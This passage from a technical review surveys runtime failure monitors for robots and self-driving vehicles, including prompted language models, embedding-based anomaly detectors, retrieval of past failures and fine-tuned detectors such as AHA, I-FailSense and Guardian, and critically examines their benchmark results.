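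The verdicts also depended on the order of the list. In one false alarm, the model decided that "a building by the road" could block the vehicle's view, although it had treated the same label as ordinary scenery in other scenes. The alarm disappeared when the researchers reordered the list for that scene, and the model flagged the missed billboard when they reordered the list for that one. A language model produces each word from all the text before it, so changes that mean nothing to a person can still alter its answer.

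These were only two scenes, and the researchers chose them because the model had made a mistake in each, so they do not show how often order matters. A team can measure that on its own monitor by shuffling the list for a few hundred scenes and counting the verdicts that flip. If many do, the monitor can query the model with several orders and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, though each check then takes several model calls. Monitors that work from images need a similar test, but one that shuffles the lines of the capability description, since the model makes its own list of objects.

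### Do newer models keep to stated limits?

The model in the 2023 tests is long out of date, and newer models may not make the same mistakes. Jindal and colleagues tested whether the leading models of September 2025 could apply limits written in the prompt. Their benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, includes 164 pairs of a limit and a generated image. One of the limits is the payload prompt from *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, which allows 10 kg per arm and nothing over 20 kg. The model has to point to the objects it may handle, and its answer counts as a violation if any point lands on an object that breaks the limit.

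Violation rates ranged from 38.6% for the best model to 75% for the worst. With 164 pairs, the best model's rate is uncertain by about seven points either way, so even at the low end of that range it would have broken the stated limits in roughly three in ten cases.

Limits on the gripper caused the most trouble, accounting for about a quarter of Opus 4.1's violations and a fifth of GPT-5's, where they tied with limits on material properties. In one case, the instructions described the gripper as a simple clamp that could not hold objects whose off-centre weight would make them rotate out of it, but GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1 all chose unsafe places to grip.

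The score mixes different kinds of error. To obey a payload limit, the model must notice the limit, estimate an object's weight from a picture and compare the two. A model that mistakes a 25 kg sack for a 15 kg one will violate the limit even if it has read the instructions correctly. The scoring rule also has a gap, because a model that pointed at nothing would commit no violations, which would correspond to a monitor flagging everything.

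A limit that the model can check by eye is therefore more useful in the description than one it has to work out. For the canteen robot, "up to 1.5 kg" could become "no full jugs, no stacks of more than four plates", provided someone has weighed the jugs and plates. For the gripper, a list of objects that slipped in trials will probably help more than the jaw width.

A violation rate alone does not show whether the stated limit affected the monitor's verdicts. One test is to change the limit in the description and keep the scene the same. If the payload limit rises from 10 kg to 30 kg, the verdict on a 20 kg box should change, but the verdict on a feather pillow should not. A monitor that gives the same answers with either limit is relying on general knowledge.

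More recent models may do better. In July 2026 Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a vision-language model that plans tasks for robots and checks their progress. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model outperformed its predecessor and other frontier models on a test of keeping to physical constraints while reasoning. They also describe it halting a humanoid robot when a person came near and resuming work once the area was clear. These are the developer's own results, and a model that outscores others can still violate many constraints.

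ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark introduced at the same time, comes closer to a monitor's job. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures whether a model refuses unsafe requests to use its tools, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks for human help when uncertain. Predicting that a task is impossible requires the model to compare the task with the robot's abilities, but it falls short of predicting that a robot will fail at a task it can usually do.

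### Does it still help to ask for reasoning?

In 2023, a prompt had to ask for step-by-step reasoning or demonstrate it. Many newer models reason by default before answering, and developers can set how much reasoning they do. Jindal and colleagues varied this setting on the limits test. More reasoning generally led to fewer violations and narrowed the gap between the smaller and larger models. But the GPT models did not improve consistently between medium and high effort, so the highest setting isn't necessarily the best. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* also reports that reasoning helped its own model follow physical constraints.

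The gain for small models matters because a monitor has to answer in time. Small models are fast and can run on the machine itself, but they were usually worse at judging physical risk. Longer reasoning recovers some of the lost accuracy but uses some of the time saved. A team should therefore compare complete settings, such as a small model with long reasoning and a large one with short reasoning, by their error rates within the machine's deadline.

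More reasoning also does not help if the model misreads the request. In one test, the robot had a gripper with sensitive skin and was not allowed to touch anything hot from friction. The image showed a climbing rope, part of it glowing and smoking. A Gemini model was asked to point to the items that met the robot's constraints. It correctly identified the hot stretch of rope and concluded that the robot should avoid it. It then gave the position of that stretch as its answer, because at the start of its reasoning it had misread the request as asking for items that violated the constraint.

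A monitor that made this mistake would report the dangerous object as the safe one. A monitor can easily reverse "meets the constraints" or a bare yes or no. Labels such as "known failure" are harder to confuse, and a program can reject an answer whose label does not match the line it copied from the description.

The structure of the reasoning may matter more than its length. Jindal and colleagues trained the same Gemini model on 200 further examples in which the reasoning always listed every object in the image, marked each as satisfying or violating the limit, and then answered. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of all those tested, and its reasoning was half as long. This object-by-object pattern is close to the one in the 2023 prompts. But the model was trained on the pattern, so the result does not show how well the same instruction would work in a prompt alone, which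 would take an afternoon to test.

These experiments varied the reasoning but did not test the effect of worked examples. A current model may copy its examples less than the 2023 model did, or may not need them at all. Developers can run the monitor on the same test scenes with and without the examples and keep them only if they help. The test should include failures that resemble none of the examples, because copying would hurt the monitor's performance on those.

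### Failures from real roads

The CARLA scenes were staged in a simulator and are a poor guide to what confuses real vehicles. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) tests several newer language models on 12 cases collected from public reports of autonomous vehicle failures. The cases include a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights, a picture of cyclists on the back of a vehicle, lines of road salt that look like lane markings, waving flags that a car took for traffic lights, and a traffic officer whose gestures a car could not interpret.

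Real failures are better test material than scenes that merely look odd, although several of the descriptions mention only what could go wrong. The set-up is close to that of the 2023 monitor. The object detector's vocabulary limits what the test can show, because it contains phrases written for these cases, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". Once the detector has matched that phrase to the image, the language model only has to judge an anomaly that the text already names. On the road, nobody will have written phrases in advance for unforeseen anomalies.

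The detector also applies a separate confidence threshold to the phrases for anomalies, because a rare object may matter even when the detector is less sure of it. This is reasonable for catching rare objects, but a lower threshold will also produce more descriptions of things that are not there. In the CARLA test, such descriptions readily led to false alarms.

The sample is also small. A model that flagged all twelve cases could still miss as many as 22% of such cases, by the same calculation as for robot trials. Some of the cases had also been in the news for years. The truck with the traffic lights dates from 2021, so a newer model may have read about it during training, and its correct answer would then be weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar scene.

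The comparison between models is qualitative, so it gives no hit rate or false positive rate to compare with those from CARLA. Cases gathered from public reports also do not show how a monitor would perform on a particular vehicle.

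## Comparing each scene with the system's past operation

A monitor can compare each new scene with logs of what the system has encountered before, which doesn't require changing any model's weights. Those logs include ordinary things that nobody would think to list in a written description, such as the potted plants along a canteen wall.

Sinha and colleagues built a detector of this kind as the first stage of AESOP, their monitor for drones and self-driving cars. An alarm triggers a slower language model, which assesses whether the anomaly matters.

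### How the score works

The detector needs nominal data and an embedding model. It works in four steps:

1. Before operation, it embeds every nominal observation and stores the vectors. In the text version, an observation is a list of objects inside a short template that describes the robot and its task. The template matters because, in early trials, an object's name alone did not capture its relation to the robot or to other objects.
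2. During operation, it embeds the new scene in the same way and computes its cosine similarity to every stored vector. This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.
3. It takes the highest of these similarities and reverses the sign: *s*(*e*) = −max cos(*e*, *eᵢ*), where *e* is the new vector and the *eᵢ* are the stored ones. A scene identical to a stored one scores −1, and less familiar scenes score higher.
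4. It raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

The threshold also comes from the nominal data. The detector scores each stored scene only against the others, because a scene would match itself perfectly. The threshold is a chosen quantile of these scores. If it is the 95% quantile, at least 95% of the stored scenes score at or below it.

Suppose that the canteen robot's store has only five scenes, with these similarities (all the numbers are invented):

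| | Plate and fork | Plate and cup | Two cups | Cup on a tray | Animal mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate and fork | – | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Plate and cup | 0.93 | – | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Two cups | 0.84 | 0.91 | – | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Cup on a tray | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 | – | 0.81 |
| Animal mug | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | – |
| **Leave-one-out score** | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.91 | −0.90 | −0.86 |

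Four of the five scenes are only 80%, so the 95% quantile is the highest score, −0.86. At the 80% quantile, the threshold would be −0.90, and the animal mug would trigger an alarm even though the robot handles it well.

Four new scenes then arrive:

| New scene | Highest similarity | Score | Result | What the robot would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and saucer | 0.92 | −0.92 | No alarm | Clear them |
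| Clear glass | 0.89 | −0.89 | No alarm | Miss the glass about a third of the time |
| Folded newspaper | 0.74 | −0.74 | Alarm | Work around it |
| Burning napkin | 0.70 | −0.70 | Alarm | Reach into the flames |

The detector is right about the saucer and the napkin. It misses the glass, which resembles a cup, and raises a false alarm over the newspaper.

With the alarm threshold set at the 95% quantile, roughly one ordinary scene in twenty will trigger an alarm, even if operation never changes. That rate may be acceptable when an alarm only starts a second check, but not when it stops the machine.

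With video, the leave-one-out step can set the threshold too low, because a frame usually has a near-copy from a fraction of a second earlier. If only the frame itself is left out, the near-copy stays in the store and makes the frame look very familiar. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, therefore leave out the whole drive that the frame came from.

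The score can also use several neighbours instead of one. Sinha and colleagues mostly used the five closest scenes, because a single neighbour worked poorly when the store was small. But one neighbour worked best in their experiment with a real drone, probably because the drone saw so few kinds of scene.

### Results on written scenes

Sinha and colleagues first tested the detector on 1,551 written scenes for a warehouse robot, 840 for a self-driving taxi and 18,400 for an air taxi that takes off and lands vertically. Each scene was a short list of objects drawn from a fixed set. The anomalies were things the machine would not ordinarily encounter, such as a leaking bleach bottle on the conveyor belt or a swarming flock of birds near the aircraft.

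Accuracy depended mainly on how many kinds of ordinary things the store covered. It rose roughly linearly with the share of nominal concepts in the store, while adding more randomly chosen scenes brought diminishing gains. In the aircraft domain, a flying bird was ordinary but a swarming flock was not. The detector could confuse these similar descriptions unless the store also contained other ordinary flying objects, such as blimps.

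An hour of logs from a new setting is therefore probably more useful than another hour from a familiar route. But the researchers could measure coverage only because they had written the list of concepts themselves, and nobody has such a list for a real street.

The detector beat GPT-4 when coverage was good. On the aircraft scenes, MPNet, a small embedding model with 110 million parameters, reached 93% accuracy, compared with 86% for GPT-4 with chain-of-thought. MPNet's accuracy depended somewhat on the threshold, falling to 83% at the 75% quantile.

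The comparison was uneven, though, because the detector had many stored nominal scenes to compare against, while GPT-4 had to judge what was ordinary without seeing any. The result is therefore better evidence that the logs are useful than that embeddings are.

### Results in simulated driving

The CARLA scenes from the 2023 study were a harder test because they had camera images and more objects. The table below gives balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of harmless scenes that trigger no alarm. GPT-4V is a version of GPT-4 that takes images, and CLIP embeds images and text in the same space.

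| Monitor | Input | True positive rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with the 2023 prompt | Text | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4, prompted | Text | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| MPNet embeddings | Text, perfect descriptions | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Mistral embeddings | Text, perfect descriptions | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4V with chain-of-thought | Image | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
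| CLIP embeddings | Image | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Mistral, with about 7 billion parameters, did much better here than MPNet. The written scenes had at most three objects each, and MPNet's accuracy tended to fall as the number of objects grew.

Mistral's accuracy of 0.95 depends on the perfect descriptions. It fell to 0.70 at best when Sinha and colleagues used the object detector's own lists. The detector often mislabelled real stop signs as pictures, so ordinary scenes and billboards produced similar text and therefore similar embeddings. The prompted models apparently worked from the detector's lists too, so GPT-3's 0.82 is better compared with Mistral's 0.70 than with its 0.95.

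With perfect descriptions, the 2023 monitor's results would give a balanced accuracy of 0.96, though that study counted successes more generously. These tests therefore don't show that embeddings are more accurate than a prompted model given the same scene description.

Embeddings have a clearer advantage in speed, because computing one takes a single pass through a model, whereas writing an answer takes one pass for every token (a word or piece of a word). On a small onboard computer, MPNet took 0.028 seconds per scene and Mistral took 0.32 seconds. GPT-4 with chain-of-thought, which the computer queried over a network, took about 19 seconds.

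### Unfamiliar roads

In the main test, the store included the same routes without their anomalies, so for almost every view of a billboard with a stop sign, it had a similar view without one. The test fairly represents a vehicle that drives the same streets every day, but not one that enters a new district.

To imitate new streets, Sinha and colleagues removed all the nominal scenes from routes on which an anomaly occurred.

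| Embeddings | False positive rate, all routes stored | False positive rate, anomaly routes removed | Balanced accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (image) | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.90, 0.71 |
| Mistral (text) | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.95, 0.89 |
| MPNet (text) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.82, 0.72 |

With CLIP, more than half of the harmless scenes on new routes caused an alarm. Its embeddings respond to the look of a street as well as its contents, so an unfamiliar row of houses can count as an anomaly. Text embeddings held up far better, but Mistral's false positive rate still almost quadrupled, although Sinha and colleagues say that text embeddings do not suffer such drops in performance. GPT-4V uses no store of past scenes, so its accuracy of 0.90 would not change on new routes, where the best embedding detector was no more accurate.

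Ronecker and colleagues compared parts of images to get more information from them. One version embeds small square patches. The other separates the image into objects and embeds each one, which also lets it mark where the anomaly is. On scenes from the same simulated dataset, the object version with a filter for small false detections caught 44% of anomalous frames with a false positive rate of 17%. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that takes images, caught 33% with a false positive rate of 3%.

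The paper calls the two comparable, and their balanced accuracy is similar (about 0.64 and 0.65), but they make very different errors. The object version was better at finding traffic lights on trucks, and GPT-4o at finding out-of-place objects such as elephants. Both missed most stop signs on billboards, with the object version catching 17% of these frames and GPT-4o 12%.

The patch version mainly reacted to unfamiliar appearance. In a scene with a traffic light on a truck, it flagged the truck, a Tesla Cybertruck that was missing from the store, rather than the combination of truck and light. It also flagged patches of vegetation and unusual buildings.

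These detectors also do not identify what is wrong. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 feasibility study, a detector trained on ordinary road surfaces produced an unlabeled heat map, while a vision-language model named the kind of problem. An operator could act more easily on the name than on the heat map.

### Novelty is not failure

An unfamiliar scene may be harmless. In the real drone experiment, a keyboard on the ground set off the detector because no keyboard had appeared in the logs. The drone could still land, and the slower language model correctly let it continue.

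Even a perfect novelty detector would make both kinds of error. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested this by simulating a monitor that always correctly identified whether an image came from outside an image classifier's normal data. They then counted how many of the classifier's mistakes the monitor caught, using 27 sets of unusual images and two classifiers for each.

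When the unusual images showed objects from new classes, every alarm was correct, because the classifier could not label those images correctly. But in more than half of these experiments, the perfect detector missed over 7% of the classifier's mistakes, all of them on ordinary images. It missed more when the unusual images were blurred, brightened, pixelated or altered by an attacker, and it also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

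The 7% figure should not be applied to robots, because it depends on the test's mix of ordinary and unusual images. But the same problem can be worse for a robot. CLIPort, the robot-arm policy, failed in many ordinary scenes, which a novelty detector would not be expected to flag.

Familiar objects can also be dangerous because of how the vehicle responds to them. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (2026) gives the example of a charged fire hose that resembles flat debris. Its method checks whether the vehicle's response fits the scene, rather than whether the scene is new.

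Another remedy is to require a second sign of trouble. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that raises an alarm only when unfamiliar observations coincide with high uncertainty in the policy's proposed actions. With this method, the keyboard would not trigger an alarm as long as the drone's policy stayed certain about how to land.

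### Keeping the store up to date

If a failed grasp gets into the nominal data, similar scenes will look safe to the monitor. Guérin and colleagues tested removing such failures from one monitor's data. One of their classifiers had misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Across all their experiments, leaving out the misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were correct. The gain was small, but there were few bad records to remove, and a robot's logs may contain far more.

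The store also becomes outdated when the policy changes. Guérin and colleagues point out that the right monitor depends on the model, because different models make different mistakes. The similarity score does not depend on the model. Suppose a software update makes the canteen robot drop stacked plates that it used to carry safely. The old successes stay in the store and the new scene closely matches them, so the monitor raises no alarm. This is an argument from how the method works, not a measured result, and the size of the effect will vary between updates.

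Each stored scene should be labelled with the software version and the outcome. After an update, the team can rerun a sample of the stored scenes, in simulation if possible, and remove those that the new version fails. A new camera or object detector may change the embeddings of ordinary scenes, so the team should recheck the false positive rate. If the embedding model changes, the team must re-embed every stored scene and recalculate the threshold, because vectors from different models aren't comparable.

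### Would the whole log fit in the prompt?

The embedding detector reduces the past to one number. A language model could instead read past cases and their outcomes and reason about what they imply for the current scene. In 2024 Sinha and colleagues considered it unreasonable to ground a prompted model in this way, partly because models can take in only a limited amount of text at once (the context window).

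That objection is now much weaker for written scenes. If each scene takes 50 tokens, the 840 taxi scenes come to 42,000 tokens and the 18,400 aircraft scenes to 920,000, so even the larger set could fit in the million-token windows that some models now have. Camera images can still exceed that limit. An hour of driving at two frames a second gives 7,200 images, or 3.6 million tokens if each image takes 500.

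A model may use the log poorly even if the whole log fits in the window. Sinha and colleagues also cited recency bias, a model's tendency to give too much weight to the last examples in its prompt, and a longer window does not remove this bias. Reading close to a million tokens for every check would also be slow and expensive, although reusing the processing of the unchanged part can save some of the work. A team trying this should test whether the verdict changes when a relevant failure moves from the end of the prompt to the middle.

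Alternatively, the monitor can copy only the records of the few closest stored scenes into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The detector already has to find these scenes to compute the similarity score. This option takes much less compute and would have worked with the context windows of 2024.

### Retrieving past failures

In *Fail-RAG*, Salvi and Hu (2026) built a monitor of this kind for warehouse and factory robots. It combines several video frames into one image, embeds the image with CLIP and retrieves the most similar records from a database of past failures. A vision-language model then receives the image, the retrieved records and a fixed answer form. For each part of the operation, such as the arm or the load, the model must choose "normal", "anomalous" or "unknown", and it can add a free-text reason.

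Retrieval raised the model's accuracy by about 25 percentage points on average across five operations, two on real robots and three in simulation. The gain was generally larger on the real robots. Salvi and Hu suggest that shadows and lighting made the stored examples more useful there.

The method did poorly on one operation, in which a mobile robot carried a stack of goods that could become unstable. The search often returned the wrong kind of failure, and in one setting the monitor did worse than without retrieval. In general, accuracy was higher when the stored scenarios lay further apart in the embedding space. A stack that is starting to slip may look too much like a stable one for CLIP to separate them.

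A team can check for this before it builds the monitor by holding back some records, searching for their nearest neighbours and counting how often these show the same type of failure. If the matches are poor, a written description or a force-sensor reading may work better than an image as the search key.

The test used only 240 images, three for each combination of 16 scenarios and five frame rates, with as few as six for one operation at one frame rate. The test images also showed the same scenarios as the records in the database, so the 25 points measure how well the monitor recognises known failures and give little indication of how it would handle a new one. Combining several frames also delays the verdict, so the monitor may report a failure after it has begun instead of predicting it.

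### Retrieving past successes

Past successes can also help a monitor, if they come from the system it watches. *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making* (Gan, Dao and Zettsu, 2025) describes a system that recommends evasive manoeuvres using dashcam cases in which human drivers avoided an accident. The system is not a monitor, but a monitor could use its search method. It first restricts the search to cases with the same type of risk, such as a conflict with a merging vehicle, and then compares embeddings of written descriptions of the events. Similar cases consistently improved the recommendations more than randomly chosen ones.

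These cases come from human drivers, which would be a problem in a monitor. A driver's successful swerve is no evidence that a particular automated vehicle can do the same, and a model that reads about it may become too confident. A monitor's examples of success should come from the machine it watches, running its current software.

The database also needs to include both successes and failures. If it holds only failures, the closest match to a harmless scene is still a failure, which could lead the model to raise a false alarm. For a clear glass near the window, the canteen robot's monitor might retrieve the ten most similar attempts and report that the robot missed the glass in six of them. The model could then compare the light and the position of the glass between the successful and failed attempts. Ten attempts chosen for their similarity are not a random sample, so the prompt should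 also include the overall rate from the capability description.

Some scenes will have no close match in the logs. The search will still return the nearest records, and the model may treat them as relevant. To prevent this, the program leaves out records below a similarity threshold and gives the model a notice that the logs contain nothing similar. The model then has to rely on the capability description and its general knowledge, and its verdict should be labeled accordingly.

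## Fine-tuning the monitor on the system's data

Fine-tuning trains the monitor on past records in advance, so it doesn't have to search them while the machine is running. It can also learn from far more examples than a prompt could hold. But people can't read or edit what it has learned, as they can with a capability description.

Most fine-tuned monitors have learned from general robot failures, usually on robots other than the one they will watch. This can make a model better at recognising a missed grasp, but it can't teach the model that a particular arm misses clear glasses lit from the side, because that fact isn't in the training data.

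### The procedure

Fine-tuning a monitor takes six steps.

1. Choose the labels. The simplest label is success or failure for a whole attempt. Failure types are more useful for choosing a remedy but take longer to assign. To warn in time, a monitor must also learn when an attempt starts to go wrong, and marking that moment by hand is slow. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, avoid the marking with a simple rule. Every image from a successful run has a target risk of 0, and in a failed run the target rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.
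2. Collect failures or make them. Real failures come from logs and trials, which take time and can damage the robot. Synthetic failures come from successful runs that a program has altered.
3. Add successful runs and some general material, such as ordinary questions about images, to help the model keep its other abilities.
4. Decide which weights to train.
5. Hold out test data. The split should keep each run whole, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Holding out entire tasks and failure types is a harder test, and a fairer one for a monitor that has to cope with failures nobody foresaw.
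6. Compare the tuned model with the same model before tuning and with the best prompted model available. Count the false alarms as well as the failures caught.

Monitors can learn from inputs other than camera images. FOREWARN, for example, adapts a vision-language model to a world model's predictions, and small detectors can learn from the policy's internal signals.

For the fourth step, most recent monitors use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A language model consists largely of matrices of weights. For a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns. The model then uses

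*W* + *BA*

in place of *W*, usually with a scaling factor on *BA*. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and the rank *r* is 32, *W* has about 16.8 million weights, while *A* and *B* together have 262,144, or 1.6% as many. Training therefore needs much less memory, and a team can store a separate addition for each version of its robot.

### AHA and its synthetic failures

Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, trained a model to explain failures as well as detect them. They used seven failure types:

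- the gripper reaches the object but does not close;
- the object slips out of the gripper on the way;
- the gripper moves to a position that is slightly off;
- the gripper turns to the wrong angle;
- the gripper does not turn when it should;
- the robot performs its actions in the wrong order;
- the robot acts on the wrong object.

Their program FailGen produces these failures in RLBench, a robot simulator. A scripted run in RLBench passes through a series of keyframes, the main poses of the task. FailGen changes a successful run at a keyframe, for instance by shifting the gripper or leaving out the command to close it. It tries every failure type at every keyframe and uses the simulator's success check to find which changes make the task fail. Since the program caused the error, it can also supply the explanation, such as "The robot gripper rotated with an incorrect roll angle".

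This gave 49,000 examples from 79 tasks. Each example pairs a question about the current step with a single image, a grid with one row per camera and one column per keyframe so far. The researchers mixed these with 665,000 general examples of answering questions about images and 100,000 of locating objects, so robot failures made up only 6% of the training data. They trained the whole language model and the layers that connect it to the image encoder, but froze the encoder.

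They then tested the 13-billion-parameter version on three sets of failures. The table shows how often each model answered correctly when asked whether a step had succeeded.

| Test set | Contents | AHA-13B | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA test set | 10 new tasks in the same simulator | 70.2% | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| ManiSkill-Fail | 4 tasks in another simulator | 100% | 68.8% | 97.1% |
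| RoboFail | 7 tasks on a real robot arm | 64.3% | 55.4% | 57.1% |

Duan and colleagues report that AHA beat GPT-4o by 10.3% in one place and by more than 20% in another. Both margins are averages over four scores: the yes-or-no verdict in the table, two measures of how closely the text of an explanation resembles the reference answer, and another language model's rating of whether the two mean the same. When GPT-4o had five worked examples in its prompt, AHA led by 12.6, 13.4 and 4.9 points on the three sets, an average of 10.3. Without the examples, AHA's average lead was 19.9 points, which is almost certainly the source of the larger figure. Adding the examples therefore closed about half of the gap.

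Much of AHA's lead over GPT-4o prompted with examples comes from wording, since the two text-similarity scores account for about four fifths of it. AHA was trained on FailGen's template answers, and FailGen also produced two of the three test sets, so these scores favored AHA's phrasing. AHA's average lead was 6.4 points on the yes-or-no verdict and 1.4 points on the rating of meaning.

The verdicts may also provide no evidence about false alarms, because RoboFail may contain only failures. Three of the other models scored exactly zero on it, as a model that always answered "success" would on such a test. A model that always answered "failure" would score 100%.

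Duan and colleagues acknowledge that AHA's explanations stay close to the failure types in its training data. In the test closest to a monitor's job, AHA replaced GPT-4V in checking whether each step of a simulated task had succeeded, and task success rose by an average of 5%.

### A separate classifier for the verdict

A recovery system needs a reliable yes or no more than an explanation, so *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) adds small classifiers that produce only a verdict. It concentrates on runs in which the robot does something sensible other than what it was told to do, such as turning a pink cube right instead of left. The researchers could create examples of these failures easily, by pairing half of their successful demonstrations with a different instruction of the same kind.

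The researchers first use LoRA to fine-tune PaliGemma2, a model with 3 billion parameters, to answer "success" or "fail". They then freeze the model and train three classifiers, each using the model's internal state at a different depth. The verdict is decided by majority vote. Each classifier gets one vote and the model's own answer gets two, so the model's answer stands if at least one classifier agrees with it.

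Accuracy on single-camera runs from the simulator used in training was 47% before tuning, 86% after LoRA and 91% with the classifiers. Grislain and colleagues also generated 400 failures using AHA's method, and their model detected 89% of them. They compare this with the 70% that Duan and colleagues published for AHA-13B on a different set of examples. The 400 runs include no successes, so the 89% measures only the true positive rate.

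This matters in their test on recordings of real robots. The published precision and recall are enough to calculate both error rates if success is the positive class, as it is in the paper's discussion of the simulated runs.

| Test | Failures caught | Successes flagged as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Same simulator as in training, one camera | 87% | 6% |
| Real robots, classifiers trained only in simulation, two cameras | 92% | 68% |
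| Real robots, classifiers trained on real recordings, two cameras | 79% | 30% |

On real images, the model trained in simulation wrongly flagged two thirds of the successful runs as failures. It may also have been biased towards answering "failure" on AHA's unfamiliar scenes, which would have raised its score there. Retraining the classifiers on 6,000 real examples cut the false alarms by more than half and brought accuracy to 74%. Qwen2.5-VL, which is about twice as large, reached 75% without fine-tuning.

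### Guardian

In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained one model to catch both faulty plans and steps that the robot carries out badly. To make faulty plans, they had a language model change an object or its destination, and used simple rules to delete, reorder or insert steps. To make badly executed steps in simulation, they altered the robot's actions much as FailGen does. They couldn't change what the arm had done in real recordings, so they either changed the instruction or replaced the final image with the first one, making it look as if the step had had no effect.

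Such shortcuts can leave traces in the training data. A model trained on copied images could learn to treat two identical pictures as the sign of failure, but a real missed grasp seldom leaves the arm and the objects exactly where they started. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) warn in *FailBench* that a detector can score well by recognising the procedure that made the failures.

Pacaud and colleagues also compared several designs. For one comparison, on reasoning, they told a larger model the cause of each failure and had it write a short chain of reasoning for every training example.

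| Training | Answer at run time | Accuracy on steps | Accuracy on plans | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Verdict only | 80% | 78% | 0.68 s |
| Sometimes with reasoning | Verdict only | 81% | 83% | 0.68 s |
| Always with reasoning | Reasoning, then verdict | 83% | 84% | 4.3 s |

The middle option suits a monitor with a deadline because it keeps most of the benefit for plans and adds no delay. In another comparison, which used several cameras, accuracy on steps was 83% when the model received the images separately and 74% when it received them as one combined image, which is evidence against AHA's image grid.

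On three sets of real-world failures it had not trained on, Guardian matched or beat GPT-4o in every comparison, by up to six points. The researchers then used it to check each step a real robot arm took, and the arm could retry after an alarm. In half of the trials, a person moved or swapped objects in the scene.

| Check on each step | Successes in 60 normal trials | Successes in 60 disturbed trials |
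|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| Same model before tuning | 28 | 25 |
| Guardian | 44 | 38 |

The untuned model helped a lot when something had gone wrong, but it may have done harm in normal trials because it often mistook successes for failures. The drop from 34 to 28 could be chance, but Guardian's gain in the disturbed trials is too large to be chance.

ARMOR, another fine-tuned detector, refines its verdict over several rounds. Pacaud and colleagues point out that it therefore needs several passes through the model for each case, and that it was trained only on badly executed steps. Navasardyan and colleagues say that its warehouse recordings are not public, which makes its results hard to check.

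### Tuned monitors against current general models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so outperforming it no longer shows that fine-tuning is worth the effort. FailBench provides a broader and more recent comparison, with 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. Three quarters of the failures were unintentional. Navasardyan and colleagues asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded.

All five models tuned to detect robot failures scored below every general model except the smallest, which has 2 billion parameters. Averaged over the sources, balanced accuracy was 0.77 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 0.75 for the open model Gemma 4 31B and 0.69 for GPT-4o. Among the tuned models, Guardian scored 0.63 and the released version of I-FailSense 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The tuned models also scored below the models they had been tuned from, so their small size does not explain their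 low scores.

Differences in format may explain part of the loss. Guardian, for instance, was trained on images taken before and after a step, while most FailBench sources are videos of whole attempts. But a monitor that works only with the format and robots in its training data is of limited use elsewhere.

Prompting a general model is not enough either. The best model got nearly a quarter of its verdicts wrong, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depends on physical contact. The models tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous, and more reasoning did not correct this.

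*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), a later study, is more favourable to fine-tuning. The task was to judge single actions by robots that GPT-6 Astra controlled in 12 benchmarks. Astra stated the purpose of each action as it acted. Afterwards, it was given that purpose and images from before and after the action, and it labelled the action as achieved or failed, with a failure type if it had failed. The researchers fine-tuned Muse Glimmer 30B, an open model from Meta, on 12,844 of these labels, using LoRA with a rank of 32.

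The judges were tested on 400 actions that people had labelled, 264 of which were failures. The last column of the table is calculated from the published scores by subtraction.

| Judge | Outcome correct | Failure type correct | Failures labelled as achieved | Successes not labelled as achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer, untuned | 52.5% | 32.6% | 25.4% | 61% |
| Muse Glimmer, tuned | 76.3% | 74.2% | 12.9% | 45% |
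| GPT-6 Astra | 79.3% | 80.7% | 7.2% | 47% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.5% | 62.1% | 30.7% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.5% | 61.0% | 29.2% | 24% |

Claude Fable 5.2 was also close to Astra, with 78.3% of outcomes and 72.7% of failure types correct. The table leaves it out because its published count of missed failures is inconsistent with its other scores. According to the published figures, it labelled 75 failures as achieved and gave the correct type for another 192, which makes 267, but there were only 264 failures.

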